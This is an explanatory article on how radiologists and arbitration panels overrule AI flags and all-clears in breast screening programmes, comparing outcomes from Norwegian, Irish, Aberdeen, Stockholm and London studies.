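# How clinicians override AI in breast screening programmes, and what outcomes follow

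## Double reading, the points where a human can overrule the AI, and how an override is judged

Breast screening means regularly X-raying the breasts of women who have no symptoms of breast cancer, to find tumours while they are small and easier to treat. Many countries have public programmes that invite women aged roughly 50 to 70 every two or three years. England's programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026).

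In most European programmes two specialists read every mammogram, which takes a great deal of their time, and specialists are scarce. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%. Some programmes have therefore handed part of the reading to AI, software that scores how suspicious each mammogram looks. A score above a chosen threshold, the operating point, produces an AI flag, which marks the examination as suspicious, and a score below it produces an AI all-clear.

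In most of these arrangements, clinicians can still override the AI, which means making a decision that goes against its output in either direction. Such decisions affect a growing number of women. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported that England's new trial would cover nearly 700,000 women over three years, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in December that recruitment for the trial, EDITH, had begun.

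### From mammogram to diagnosis

A screening mammogram normally consists of four images, two of each breast, with one taken from above and one at an angle from the side. A mammogram cannot confirm cancer, so if something looks suspicious, the programme calls the woman back (a recall) to an assessment clinic. In the Irish programme, clinic staff take further X-ray views, use ultrasound and, if they are still worried, take a tissue sample, according to *Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of imaging methods.

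In double reading, two readers judge each mammogram. When they disagree, the examination goes to arbitration, also called consensus discussion, where one or more clinicians decide whether to recall the woman. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes this as the European standard, while single reading is the norm in the United States. Centres differ in which examinations they arbitrate. One of the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied sent only disagreements to arbitration, which came to 3.9% of examinations under ordinary human reading. The other also sent cases where both readers wanted a recall, and arbitrated 11.3%.

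BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for screening every two years. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and if either gives a 2 ("probably benign") or higher, the examination goes to a consensus discussion. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) analysed 487,118 women screened this way, with two years of follow-up.

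If their counts are scaled down to a programme of 10,000 women, both radiologists clear 8,973. The other 1,027 go to consensus, 735 because one radiologist saw something suspicious and 292 because both did. The panel recalls 406 women and returns 621 to routine screening. Assessment finds cancer in 62 of the 406, and the other 344 have had a false alarm. Over the next two years, doctors diagnose 19 more women with interval cancers, which appear after a screen that found nothing and before the next scheduled one. About 15 of these cancers arise in women whom both radiologists had cleared, two or three in women whom the panel had returned to routine screening, and one in a woman whose recall had found nothing.

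Five measures summarise how a programme like this performs.

| Measure | Formula | Norwegian figures |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | women recalled ÷ women screened | 406 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1% |
| Cancer detection rate | cancers found at screening ÷ women screened × 1,000 | 62 ÷ 10,000 × 1,000 = 6.2 per 1,000 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) of recall | recalled women found to have cancer ÷ women recalled | 62 ÷ 406 = 15% |
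| Sensitivity | cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers) | 62 ÷ (62 + 19) = 77% |
| Specificity | women without cancer and not recalled ÷ all women without cancer | 9,576 ÷ 9,919 = 96.5% |

The detection rate is the recall rate multiplied by the PPV. A programme can therefore raise its PPV by recalling fewer women, but miss cancers as a result. Programmes also start from quite different PPVs. Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level* reports that 68,664 recalls in England in 2023/24 led to 16,677 cancer diagnoses, which works out to a PPV of 24%. England's three-year screening interval may explain part of the difference from other programmes, because it gives cancers longer to grow between mammograms.

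Sensitivity needs the most care because it depends on how long after screening researchers count cancers. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and also counted cancers found at the next scheduled screen. On that definition, human double reading had a sensitivity of 48%. Much of the gap between this figure and Norway's 77% comes from the larger number of cancers in the denominator.

### Where the AI comes in

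*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies covering about a million examinations and groups the AI's roles into three types: second reader, triage, and marking the image while a human reads it. In two further arrangements, the AI is used only after a human has called the examination normal. The human's opportunity to overrule the AI differs with each role.

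| Role of the AI | How it works | Where a human can dismiss a flag | Where a human can recall despite an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | The AI replaces one of the two human readers | At arbitration | The human reader raises a suspicion and arbitration upholds it |
| Triage | The score decides whether one or two humans read the examination | Readers judge a high-scoring examination normal | The single reader of a low-scoring examination asks for a recall |
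| Marks on the image | Readers see the AI's marks and score as they read | The reader disregards the mark | The reader acts on something the AI left unmarked |
| Prompt after a human "normal" | The software asks for a second look if the score is high | The reader keeps to "normal" | The reader recalls as usual, and no prompt appears |
| Extra reader | The AI checks examinations that double reading has already cleared | An additional review sends the woman back to routine screening | Double reading recalls her without sight of the AI's output |

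Some designs remove the chance for a human to overrule the AI. Under an either-positive rule, a flag from the AI alone triggers a recall, with no arbitration. In some triage schemes, the software clears the lowest-scoring examinations without any human reading, so no reader can add a recall. A few also recall the highest-scoring women automatically. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* tested a design in which the AI counts as the second reader only when it agrees with the first. When they disagree, a second human reads the mammogram, as in ordinary double reading. If only the AI flagged the examination and the second human also sees nothing, the flag lapses without panel discussion.

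Most of the studies in the review by Sossavi and colleagues were simulations on old images, which limits the evidence they provide about overrides. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, several research teams used the historical arbitration decision as the result or, where there was none, the original second reader's opinion. The people who made those decisions had never seen an AI flag. The pooled recall rate for AI as second reader was 1.12 times that of double reading (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.39), and Sossavi and colleagues attributed the spread to arbitration rules and threshold choices. The simulated results therefore leave large uncertainty about how human arbitrators would respond to a live flag.

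Aberdeen used AI as an extra reader in live screening in 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women who had ordinary double reading while the AI's output stayed hidden. The software flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled, and reviewers then looked at these cases again with the AI's marks visible. They recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. They dismissed the other 1,290 flags. In 54% of dismissals the area looked no different from the previous mammogram, in 30% it had benign features, and in 7% the AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel. Nearly two thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less.

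### Two directions and four outcomes

A dismissed flag is an AI flag after which clinicians decide not to recall the woman. This spares her a worrying wait and perhaps a needle biopsy if she has no cancer, but misses a chance to diagnose her earlier if she does. An added recall is one that clinicians make even though the AI gave the all-clear. It is right if assessment finds a cancer that the software missed, and wrong if it is a false alarm.

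An override rate alone is weak evidence about the clinicians, because the AI's operating point determines how many flags they face. In Aberdeen the AI flagged 14.6% of examinations, while the human readers recalled 4.5%. Unless the reviewers were willing to triple the recall rate, they had to dismiss most of the flags. With a stricter operating point, the same reviewers using the same judgement would have dismissed fewer. Override counts also exclude errors from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better, because clinicians who make these errors have accepted the AI's output.

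### The verification gap

When a reader recalls a woman the AI did not flag, tests at the assessment clinic show within weeks whether she has cancer. When a reader dismisses an AI flag, the woman has no further tests. If she did have cancer, it is found later, either as an interval cancer, perhaps when she notices a lump, or as a next-round cancer two or three years later. Because of this verification gap, clinicians find out about their false alarms quickly but about their wrong dismissals late, if at all, which makes it hard to learn from the dismissals.

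When de Vries and colleagues published the Aberdeen figures, three-year follow-up was not yet available, so nobody could say how many of the 1,290 dismissals were mistakes. EDITH's follow-up will take just as long because England screens every three years. A woman whom the trial's readers clear in 2029 will have her next mammogram in about 2032.

The problem predates AI. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues reviewed 26 papers on arbitration and consensus, selected from 601, and named insufficient follow-up and reporting of interval cancers as a weakness of the evidence. A programme's headline statistics may not fill this gap. *Measuring our rate of interval breast cancers*, from Ireland's public health service, the HSE, describes a rate per 10,000 women who had a normal result. Such a rate doesn't separate women whose results a panel debated from those whose results raised no doubts.

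Even complete follow-up can't always show whether an override was right. A later cancer may be a new tumour or may be in a different part of the breast from the one the AI marked. Martiniussen and colleagues cite an earlier Norwegian review of interval cancers in women whose recall had found no cancer. The recall had been for the same finding as the later cancer in only 42.9% of cases. A dismissal can also look right only because the cancer has not yet been detected.

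Giving a more sensitive test to women whom the mammogram readers have cleared could narrow the gap. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial among women with negative mammograms and a high AI estimate of cancer risk. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower in those who had an MRI scan. A risk estimate is not quite the same as a flag, but a programme could offer the same scan to a random sample of women with dismissed flags. It would then learn within weeks whether readers had missed cancers, instead of waiting years for interval cancers to appear.

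### Why a high PPV does not convict the panel

The cancer rate among the women whom the panel recalled is not a reliable guide to the rate among those it dismissed, who were not tested. Suppose an AI flags 100 women whom the human readers had cleared. A panel recalls ten of them, and three turn out to have cancer. The PPV is 30%, twice the Norwegian average. A critic who applied that rate to the 90 dismissed women would expect 27 of them to have cancer, and might conclude that the panel is dismissing good flags.

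The relevant figure for recalling more women is the marginal PPV, the chance of cancer in the next woman in line. The panel did not draw its ten women at random but picked the ten whose images worried it most. If it ranks women better than chance, the average PPV among those already recalled will overstate the marginal PPV. Suppose the next ten on its list include one cancer and the last 80 none. Recalling 20 women would then find four cancers, an average PPV of 20%, although the PPV among the second ten is only 10%. Recalling all 100 would find the same four cancers, a PPV of 4%.

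The 30% PPV does not show that the panel chose well either. A careless panel that picked ten women more or less arbitrarily might also find three cancers, and it would in fact miss about 27 others. Because the PPV is the same in both cases, someone has to follow the 90 women the panel did not pick, or test a sample of them, to tell a careful panel from a careless one.

The Aberdeen data show how wrong the critic's calculation can be. Eleven cancers in 55 recalls is a PPV of 20%. Applying that rate to the 1,290 dismissed flags would predict 258 missed cancers, in a group where double reading and the AI's extra flags together had found 117. De Vries and colleagues calculated that with a stricter operating point, the extra reviews would have raised recalls by 9.3% instead of 11.3% and found one fewer cancer. That means about 45 recalls would have yielded ten cancers, and the next ten recalls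 one more. A lower yield from the additional recalls is expected, but one cancer is too few to give a reliable rate.

### How human panels treat human readers

Clinicians overruled each other in double reading before AI was introduced, and their record provides a baseline for comparing overrides of AI. In the Norwegian study, one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal in 697 of the 3,024 screen-detected cancers, or 23%. *Screening-detected breast cancers* (Hofvind, Geller and colleagues, 2009) found almost the same share, 23.6%, among cancers detected in 1,033,870 earlier Norwegian screenings. The share was lower in a London audit, *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013), where the readers disagreed on 57 of 670 cancers, or 8.5%. The difference may be partly procedural,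 since UK reporting systems allow the second reader to see the first reader's opinion, whereas the Norwegian radiologists score independently.

Three more sets of figures come from the island of Ireland. *Arbitration and Consenus in a National Breast Screening Program* (Shaw, Flanagan and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the arbitrated cases at one centre of the Irish programme. Healy and colleagues later studied a Dublin centre, and their work is summarised in Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the ‘single-reader paradigm’* and AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reviewed two years of consensus meetings at a single unit in Northern Ireland. The table counts only examinations on which the two readers disagreed.

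| Programme | Disagreements | Share dismissed | Cancers among women recalled | Later cancers among women dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2006–2017 | 35,818 | 75% | 697 of 8,810 (7.9%) | 340 of 27,008 (1.3%) |
| Ireland, 2000–2005 | 1,351 | 54% | 72 of 617 (11.7%) | 9 of 734 (1.2%) |
| Ireland, 2010–2014 | 2,565 | 60% | 108 of about 1,030 (10.5%) | 8 interval, 12 next-round |
| Northern Ireland, 2021–2022 | 815 | 62% | 40 of 312 (12.8%) | not reported |

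It is therefore normal for a panel to dismiss more than half of the cases a single reader flags. The panels also separated women with cancer from those without it fairly well, since the women they recalled were six to ten times as likely to have cancer found as the women they dismissed. The last column is the weakest, for the reasons already given. AuntMinnieEurope reports that interval cancers were poorly documented in the Healy study, and the study's next-round figure covers only cancers at the original site of concern.

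Women whom the panel dismisses after a flag still have a higher risk of later cancer than women whom nobody flagged. In Norway, 3.9 per 1,000 dismissed women had an interval cancer within two years, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 women whom both radiologists had cleared. After adjustment for age and for first or later screening, dismissed women had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.9) and 2.8 times the odds of a cancer at the next screening round. The interval cancers that followed a dismissal had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% had spread to the lymph nodes, much as in other interval cancers. When only one radiologist had flagged a woman and the panel recalled her, the cancers found had a median diameter of 11 mm, and 16% had spread to the lymph nodes. Some of that difference reflects slower-growing disease. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*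 cautions that finding the kind of small, low-grade cancers a second reader adds may lead to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

Raised odds alone do not justify recalling every woman the panels dismissed, because the extra recalls would have found few cancers. Had the Norwegian panels recalled all 30,242 women they dismissed, including those whom both radiologists had flagged, the recall rate would have risen from 4.1% to 10.3%. The extra recalls could have brought forward at most the 394 cancers that doctors later found in these women, a PPV of 1.3%. Shaw and colleagues calculated that recalling every arbitrated woman at their Irish centre would have raised the recall rate from 4.4% to 5% and the detection rate from 7.46 to 7.53 per 1,000. Martiniussen and colleagues instead suggest an extra mammogram one year after a dismissal, or using AI at the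 consensus discussion.

An extra review prompted by an AI flag sometimes reverses an arbitration panel's decision not to recall a woman. In Aberdeen, four of the 11 cancers found by these reviews had already been through arbitration without a recall. Most missed cancers, though, never reach arbitration. In Norway, 735 of the 911 interval cancers were in women whom both radiologists had scored as normal. Many of those tumours were probably not visible at screening, since informed reviews find only 20–25% of interval cancers visible on the earlier mammogram. If the AI flagged one of the visible ones, human arbitrators would review it for the first time.

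## Stockholm: a consensus panel that rejected 95% of the flags raised by AI alone

In a trial at Capio St Göran Hospital in Stockholm, consensus panels judged nearly 1,900 examinations that only the AI had flagged. The trial, ScreenTrustCAD, ran from April 2021 to June 2022 and included 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 who came for routine screening. Two radiologists and an AI product, Insight MMG from the South Korean company Lunit, each read every mammogram without seeing the other two results. If any of the three flagged an examination, a consensus panel of two radiologists decided whether to recall the woman.

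The hospital's 11 breast radiologists, who had a median of 17 years' experience, did the first readings and also sat on the panels, depending on who was available. Panel members could see the AI's score for the examination, as well as an outline and separate score for each suspicious area. They also knew how their colleagues had read the images, so when a flag came from the AI alone, they knew that two colleagues had found nothing suspicious in the same mammogram.

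Before the trial began, the researchers set the AI's threshold for flagging an examination at a score of 53.4 out of 100. They chose this threshold because, on 6,625 older examinations, one radiologist plus the AI would have found 2% more cancers than two radiologists. In the trial, the AI flagged 5.7% of the women, well under half the share it flagged in Aberdeen.

### Replacing one radiologist with the AI

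Every woman had all three readings, so the researchers could estimate the results of other arrangements by leaving out one or two readers. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) compared four arrangements, each ending with a consensus panel.

| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Share of flagged women dismissed | Cancers found | PPV of recall |
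|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 60% | 250 | 15% |
| One radiologist plus AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 69% | 261 | 17% |
| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 73% | 246 | 29% |
| Two radiologists plus AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 71% | 269 | 16% |

One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, a ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The researchers wanted to rule out a drop of more than 15% in cancers found, and they did so easily.

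Replacing a radiologist with the AI sent 21% more women to the panel, yet the panel recalled 4% fewer. Dembrower and colleagues attribute the result to the AI being sensitive enough to pick up the cancers and the panel being good at dismissing the AI's false positives.

These comparisons are limited because the panel decided each case only once, with all three readings in view. The row for two radiologists does not quite represent ordinary double reading, because the panel could see when the AI had cleared a woman and may have dismissed a radiologist's flag because of it. The row for AI only is even less reliable. At least one radiologist had also flagged the woman in 227 of its 246 cancers, and the panel knew this. If the AI had been the only reader, the panel would have seen no radiologist's flag for those 227 women and might have dismissed some of the AI's flags.

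The hospital put the AI into routine use as its second reader in June 2023. Imaging Technology News (2024) describes a comparison of nine months of this routine with nine months of ordinary double reading in 2018–2019. According to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024), the share of examinations flagged rose from 7.4% to 8.7%, while the recall rate fell from 2.8% to 2.5%. The share of flagged examinations that panels dismissed therefore rose from about 62% to about 71%, much as in the trial.

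Both outlets also report that the cancer detection rate rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per 1,000, but the counts that AuntMinnie gives don't match those rates. It reports 93 cancers in 16,217 examinations before the change and 154 in 26,629 after it, or 5.7 and 5.8 per 1,000. In a September 2025 talk covered by Nicholls in *One AI, one radiologist*, Karin Dembrower, the hospital's head breast radiologist, later put the fall in recalls at 26% and the rise in detection at 12.2%. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of either change was due to the AI.

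### Recalls and cancers by who raised the flag

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the trial data in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, grouping the flagged women by which readers had flagged them. The last column of the table below shows confirmed cancers as a share of all flags in the row, including those the panel dismissed.

| Who flagged the woman | Flags | Recalled by the panel | Cancers | PPV of recall | Confirmed cancers per 1,000 flags |
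|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist alone | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 283 |

The recalls in the table add up to 1,353, but the abstract gives a total of 1,348 and doesn't explain the difference. The difference is too small to matter here, since even removing all five extra recalls from the row for AI alone would only lower the share recalled from 4.6% to 4.3%.

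A larger difference between the two papers is that the 2025 analysis covers 54,991 women and 235 cancers, 590 women and 34 cancers fewer than in 2023. Cancer was more than ten times as common in the women left out as in the whole trial, so many of them had probably reported a lump. Swedish programmes include such women in the screening population, and the researchers had already planned a separate analysis without them. Leaving them out barely changes the row for AI alone, which would show 1,898 flags, 87 recalls and the same 19 cancers if calculated from the 2023 totals.

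The PPV of recall was more than six times as high for flags from the AI alone as for flags from one radiologist alone, and nine times as high as for flags from both radiologists but not the AI. However, flags from both radiologists led to more confirmed cancers per 1,000 flags (14, against 10 for the AI alone), because the panel recalled more than half of the women flagged by both radiologists and fewer than one in twenty of those flagged only by the AI. Flags from the AI alone led to about twice as many confirmed cancers per flag as flags from one radiologist alone, but with only 19 and 9 cancers, the difference could be due to chance (ratio 2.1, approximate 95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.6).

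Neither column gives the true rate of cancer among flagged women. The PPV is probably too high, because the panel chose which women to recall. The count per flag is a minimum, since it treats every dismissed woman as healthy. It is particularly uninformative for AI-only flags, because 1,800 of those 1,886 women had no further tests.

For all 19 cancers that the AI alone flagged, it had marked the place where the biopsy then found the cancer, so the detections were not coincidences. Subtracting the 2023 totals for two radiologists from those for all three readers shows that 11 of the 19 were invasive, and that five of these were larger than 2 cm or had spread to the lymph nodes. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes two of the women. One, aged 55, had a 9 mm invasive tumour that had reached a lymph node. The other, aged 49, had a 6 mm tumour and an AI score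 of 54, so the AI would have missed her at a slightly stricter operating point.

Of the cancers flagged only by AI, 58% were invasive, compared with 78% of those flagged by at least one radiologist. The rest were mainly ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, which may never cause harm. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that when only invasive cancers were counted, the PPV for AI-only flags fell from 22% to 13%, still about four times the PPV for flags by one radiologist alone.

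### Recalls despite an AI all-clear

The same table shows that the panel also overrode the AI by recalling women it had cleared. One or both radiologists had flagged 2,487 of these women. The panel recalled 623 of them, and 18 had cancer, a PPV of 2.9%. These recalls accounted for 46% of all recalls and 54% of all false alarms, but only 8% of the cancers.

This evidence is much firmer than the trial's evidence on dismissed flags, because assessment clinics examined all 623 women. If an AI all-clear had automatically cancelled these recalls, 605 women would have avoided a false alarm and 18 would have had their cancer diagnosed later, or about 34 false alarms avoided for each delayed diagnosis. Reasonable people could disagree about that trade, but many programmes would hesitate to miss 8% of the cancers they now detect.

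The radiologists' flags were not poor in general, since the PPVs of 3.4% and 2.5% apply only to women on whom the AI disagreed with them. When exactly one radiologist had flagged a woman, whatever the AI's output, the panel recalled 507 women and found 70 cancers, a PPV of 14%. That is slightly better than the panels in Ireland and Norway did on disagreements between two humans. The PPV was 25% among the 244 recalled women whom the AI had also flagged, and 3.4% among the 263 whom it had not. An AI all-clear was therefore a good reason to doubt a single radiologist's flag, and the panel seems to have used it less than it could have.

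Flags raised by a single radiologist but not by the AI led to 4.8 confirmed cancers per 1,000 flags, compared with 4.3 per 1,000 among all women in the analysis, flagged or not. On confirmed cases alone, such a flag was a weak indicator of cancer, though the real gap could be wider because some of the dismissed women may also have had cancer.

### Did the panel mistrust the AI?

Dembrower and colleagues (2025) suggest that radiologists rely more on a colleague's opinion than on the AI's, and that this may hide some of the AI's benefit. Others have put this more strongly. Lunit (2025), which sells the software and reimbursed the hospital's costs for the trial, called it a "trust gap". The accompanying editorial, by the Duke University radiologist Lars Grimm, is titled *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*. Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, writes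 that clinicians are up to three times more likely to trust a human opinion than the AI's. That figure comes from dividing one recall share, 14.2%, by another, 4.6%, and the trial did not measure trust itself.

Some evidence suggests that the panel mistrusted the AI, and the best of it comes from the women whom one radiologist had flagged. The panel recalled 14% of these women when neither the other radiologist nor the AI had flagged them, 57% when only the other radiologist also had, and 39% when only the AI also had. Yet the AI's agreement was the better sign of cancer. Even if none of the women the panel dismissed had cancer, the rate was 9.7% among those whom the AI and one radiologist had flagged. Among those whom both radiologists but not the AI had flagged, it was probably no higher than 2.5%, assuming that the panel recalled the more worrying cases.

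Even so, the panel did take the AI into account. An AI flag raised the share of women recalled by about 25 percentage points, whether one radiologist had flagged them or both had. A group can also have a high cancer rate while most of the women in it are easy to clear. If the women flagged by the AI and one radiologist included some with obvious tumours and many with harmless cysts, a panel that trusted the AI completely might still recall only 39% of them.

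The researchers concede an alternative explanation, which is that the mammograms may "contain image signs that are less obvious for a radiologist", as AuntMinnie quotes them. By definition, two experienced radiologists have already passed over whatever the AI alone has flagged, and the panel consists of two more radiologists with similar training. The outline shows them where to look, but they may still see nothing there that they would normally recall a woman for. Dembrower said in the hospital's announcement, Capio S:t Göran's *10 gånger fler cancerfall hittas när AI har flaggat en mammografiundersökning*, that radiologists tend to agree with each other and see the same things, which fits this explanation at least as well as mistrust.

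On this account, a panel with no prejudice against AI would produce the same figures. Only a few of the AI-only flags would mark a sign that humans could recognise. The panel would recall those few women, and a large share of them would have cancer. The panel also had information that the AI lacked, including each woman's medical history. In Aberdeen, the most common reason for dismissing a flag was that the area looked the same on the previous mammogram, which is unrelated to trust in AI.

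Dembrower and colleagues (2023) also thought that panel members were "nudged towards a negative decision" because they knew that two colleagues had found nothing suspicious. This explanation attributes the rejections to deference to colleagues rather than distrust of AI. An AI-only flag came with two normal readings from radiologists, whereas a flag from one radiologist alone came with one normal reading from a radiologist and one from the AI. A fair test of how the panel treats AI would compare its recall rate for AI-only flags with its rate for women flagged by one radiologist but not by two others. The trial could not make this comparison because only two radiologists read each woman's mammograms.

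A radiologist who raised a flag may also have defended it on the panel, which could include someone who had done the first reading. If the panel's two members had been picked at random from the hospital's 11 radiologists, the one who raised the flag would have been there about 18% of the time. When the flag came from the AI, no panel member had a finding of their own to defend. Radiologists can also have reasons for a flag that aren't in the image. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish study that used the same software, notes that the screening radiologists could see a woman's biopsy history and any symptom she had reported. The 2025 analysis probably removed most of the women with lumps, but not every difference in the information available to the radiologists and the AI.

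To separate these explanations, researchers could show the panel each outlined area without saying whether a colleague or the AI had drawn it, and leave out the other readers' opinions. If the panel then recalled many more of the AI's cases, the label or the colleagues' opinions must have been holding it back, whereas if it still recalled about 5%, the images themselves would be the more likely reason. ScreenTrustCAD did not do this, and neither did *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a later study with a similar design, in which the consensus panel also had access to the AI's results.

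Aberdeen's reviewers recalled 4.1% of the women flagged by the AI but not recalled by double reading, and 20% of those recalled had cancer. The Stockholm figures are 4.6% and 22%. Because the figures are so similar, the Stockholm result is unlikely to reflect the habits of one group of radiologists, but either mistrust of the AI or hard-to-see signs could produce it in both places. On present evidence, the Stockholm panel probably gave too little weight to the AI when it agreed with one radiologist and not the other. The case that the panel wrongly dismissed flags raised by the AI alone is much weaker, and depends on what later happened to the women it did not recall.

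### The 1,800 women with no published follow-up

The researchers planned to follow the women for 23 months and look for interval cancers in those the panel had dismissed. The last woman had her mammogram in June 2022, so that period ended in May 2024. In December 2024, Dembrower expected interval-cancer results by June 2025, according to AuntMinnie. The Vienna radiologist Pascal Baltzer, who also spoke at the September 2025 meeting that Nicholls covered, still described interval-cancer data as the next step for the field. As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have published the results. Despite the title of the editorial, Grimm also writes that longer follow-up is needed to show how many cancers the panels missed.

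Of the women the panel recalled after a flag from one radiologist alone, 3.4% turned out to have cancer. For the 1,800 dismissed women to have been equally worth recalling as a group, follow-up would have to show that roughly 62 of them had a cancer that assessment could have found. In Norway, doctors later found cancer in 1.3% of the women whom panels had dismissed after two radiologists disagreed. At that rate, there would be about 23 cancers in the Stockholm group.

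The 23 cancers would hardly justify recalling all 1,800 women, which would have raised the recall rate from 2.5% to 5.7%. But the panel could choose which women to recall, and the AI gives a score as well as a flag. If most of the later cancers turned up among the few hundred women with the highest scores, the panel should have recalled more of those women and could still have dismissed the rest. The follow-up will therefore be most useful if the researchers break it down by AI score and check whether each later cancer appeared in the area the AI had outlined.

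## London: arbitrators who cancelled the AI's early detections

Two London screening centres have the kind of follow-up that Stockholm still lacks. Warren and colleagues had present-day readers arbitrate mammograms from 50,000 women, most of them screened in 2016, with Google's mammography AI as the second reader. Medical records already showed which women had later developed cancer, so the researchers could count how many of the AI flags dismissed by arbitrators had been right. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), tested the same software without arbitrators.

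### Arbitrating old mammograms

The researchers left out 4,354 women whose mammograms the AI could not process, for instance because of breast implants, and 44 whose records were incomplete or contradictory. For each of the other 45,602 women, they compared a human arm, which used the two readers who had judged the mammogram at the time, with an AI arm, in which the AI replaced the second reader. They then applied each centre's usual arbitration rule. Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while centre 2 arbitrated every examination that either reader had flagged.

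This produced 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers arbitrated in pairs. Each pair first looked at the mammogram and any from the previous screening round. They then saw the first reader's opinion and either the second reader's opinion or the AI's output, which showed boxes around suspicious areas without scores.

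This design avoids the verification gap of live trials. The pairs' decisions had no effect on anyone's care, so the researchers could judge both recalls and dismissals by whether the woman was diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of the mammogram, which is long enough to include the next three-yearly screen. Of the 723 women who had cancer by this definition, 352 had cancers found by the original screening, 136 had interval cancers, and 235 had next-round cancers.

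This design made the arbitration artificial. The pairs worked outside their normal hours and knew that their mistakes would not harm any woman. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and the readers' training in interpreting it consisted of a ten-minute video and 100 worked examples. The researchers also adjusted the sample. They added interval cancers from other years because the centres' databases held too few to match the national figures, and they replaced women who had no follow-up mammogram with similar women who did.

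The human arm shows how much a decision can depend on who arbitrates. The original clinicians had recalled all 352 women with screen-detected cancers. Given the same images and the same two opinions, the study's pairs of arbitrators decided against recalling 26 of them. They also recalled 21 women with interval or next-round cancers that the original screening had not diagnosed. Changing the arbitrators therefore changed the result for 47 women with cancer, although the number recalled fell only from 352 to 347. With this much variation, a difference of a few cancers between the two arms is weak evidence that either detects more.

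### Before and after arbitration

The table shows the share of cancers each arm flagged before arbitration and the share it recalled afterwards. A cancer counts as flagged if either reader flagged it.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
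| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 women with cancer and the human arm 403. After arbitration, 356 remained flagged in the AI arm and 347 in the human arm, so the AI arm's lead fell from 70 to nine. The initial lead came from interval and next-round cancers, which better reading could find earlier. The arbitrators dismissed three quarters of these early detections in the AI arm and 59% in the human arm.

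Final sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher in the AI arm (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). The interval excludes a loss of more than five points, the margin the researchers had set in advance, but it includes zero, so the result does not show an improvement. The AI arm recalled 3.9% of women with a PPV of 20.0%, and the human arm recalled 4.2% with a PPV of 18.0%.

Using the AI also increased arbitrations, from 891 to 2,158 at centre 1 (3.9% to 9.4% of examinations) and from 2,558 to 3,125 at centre 2 (11.3% to 13.8%). Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI arm still saved 36% of reading time at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. But applying that assumption to their own counts gives a saving of about a third at each centre, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated across five screening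 services.

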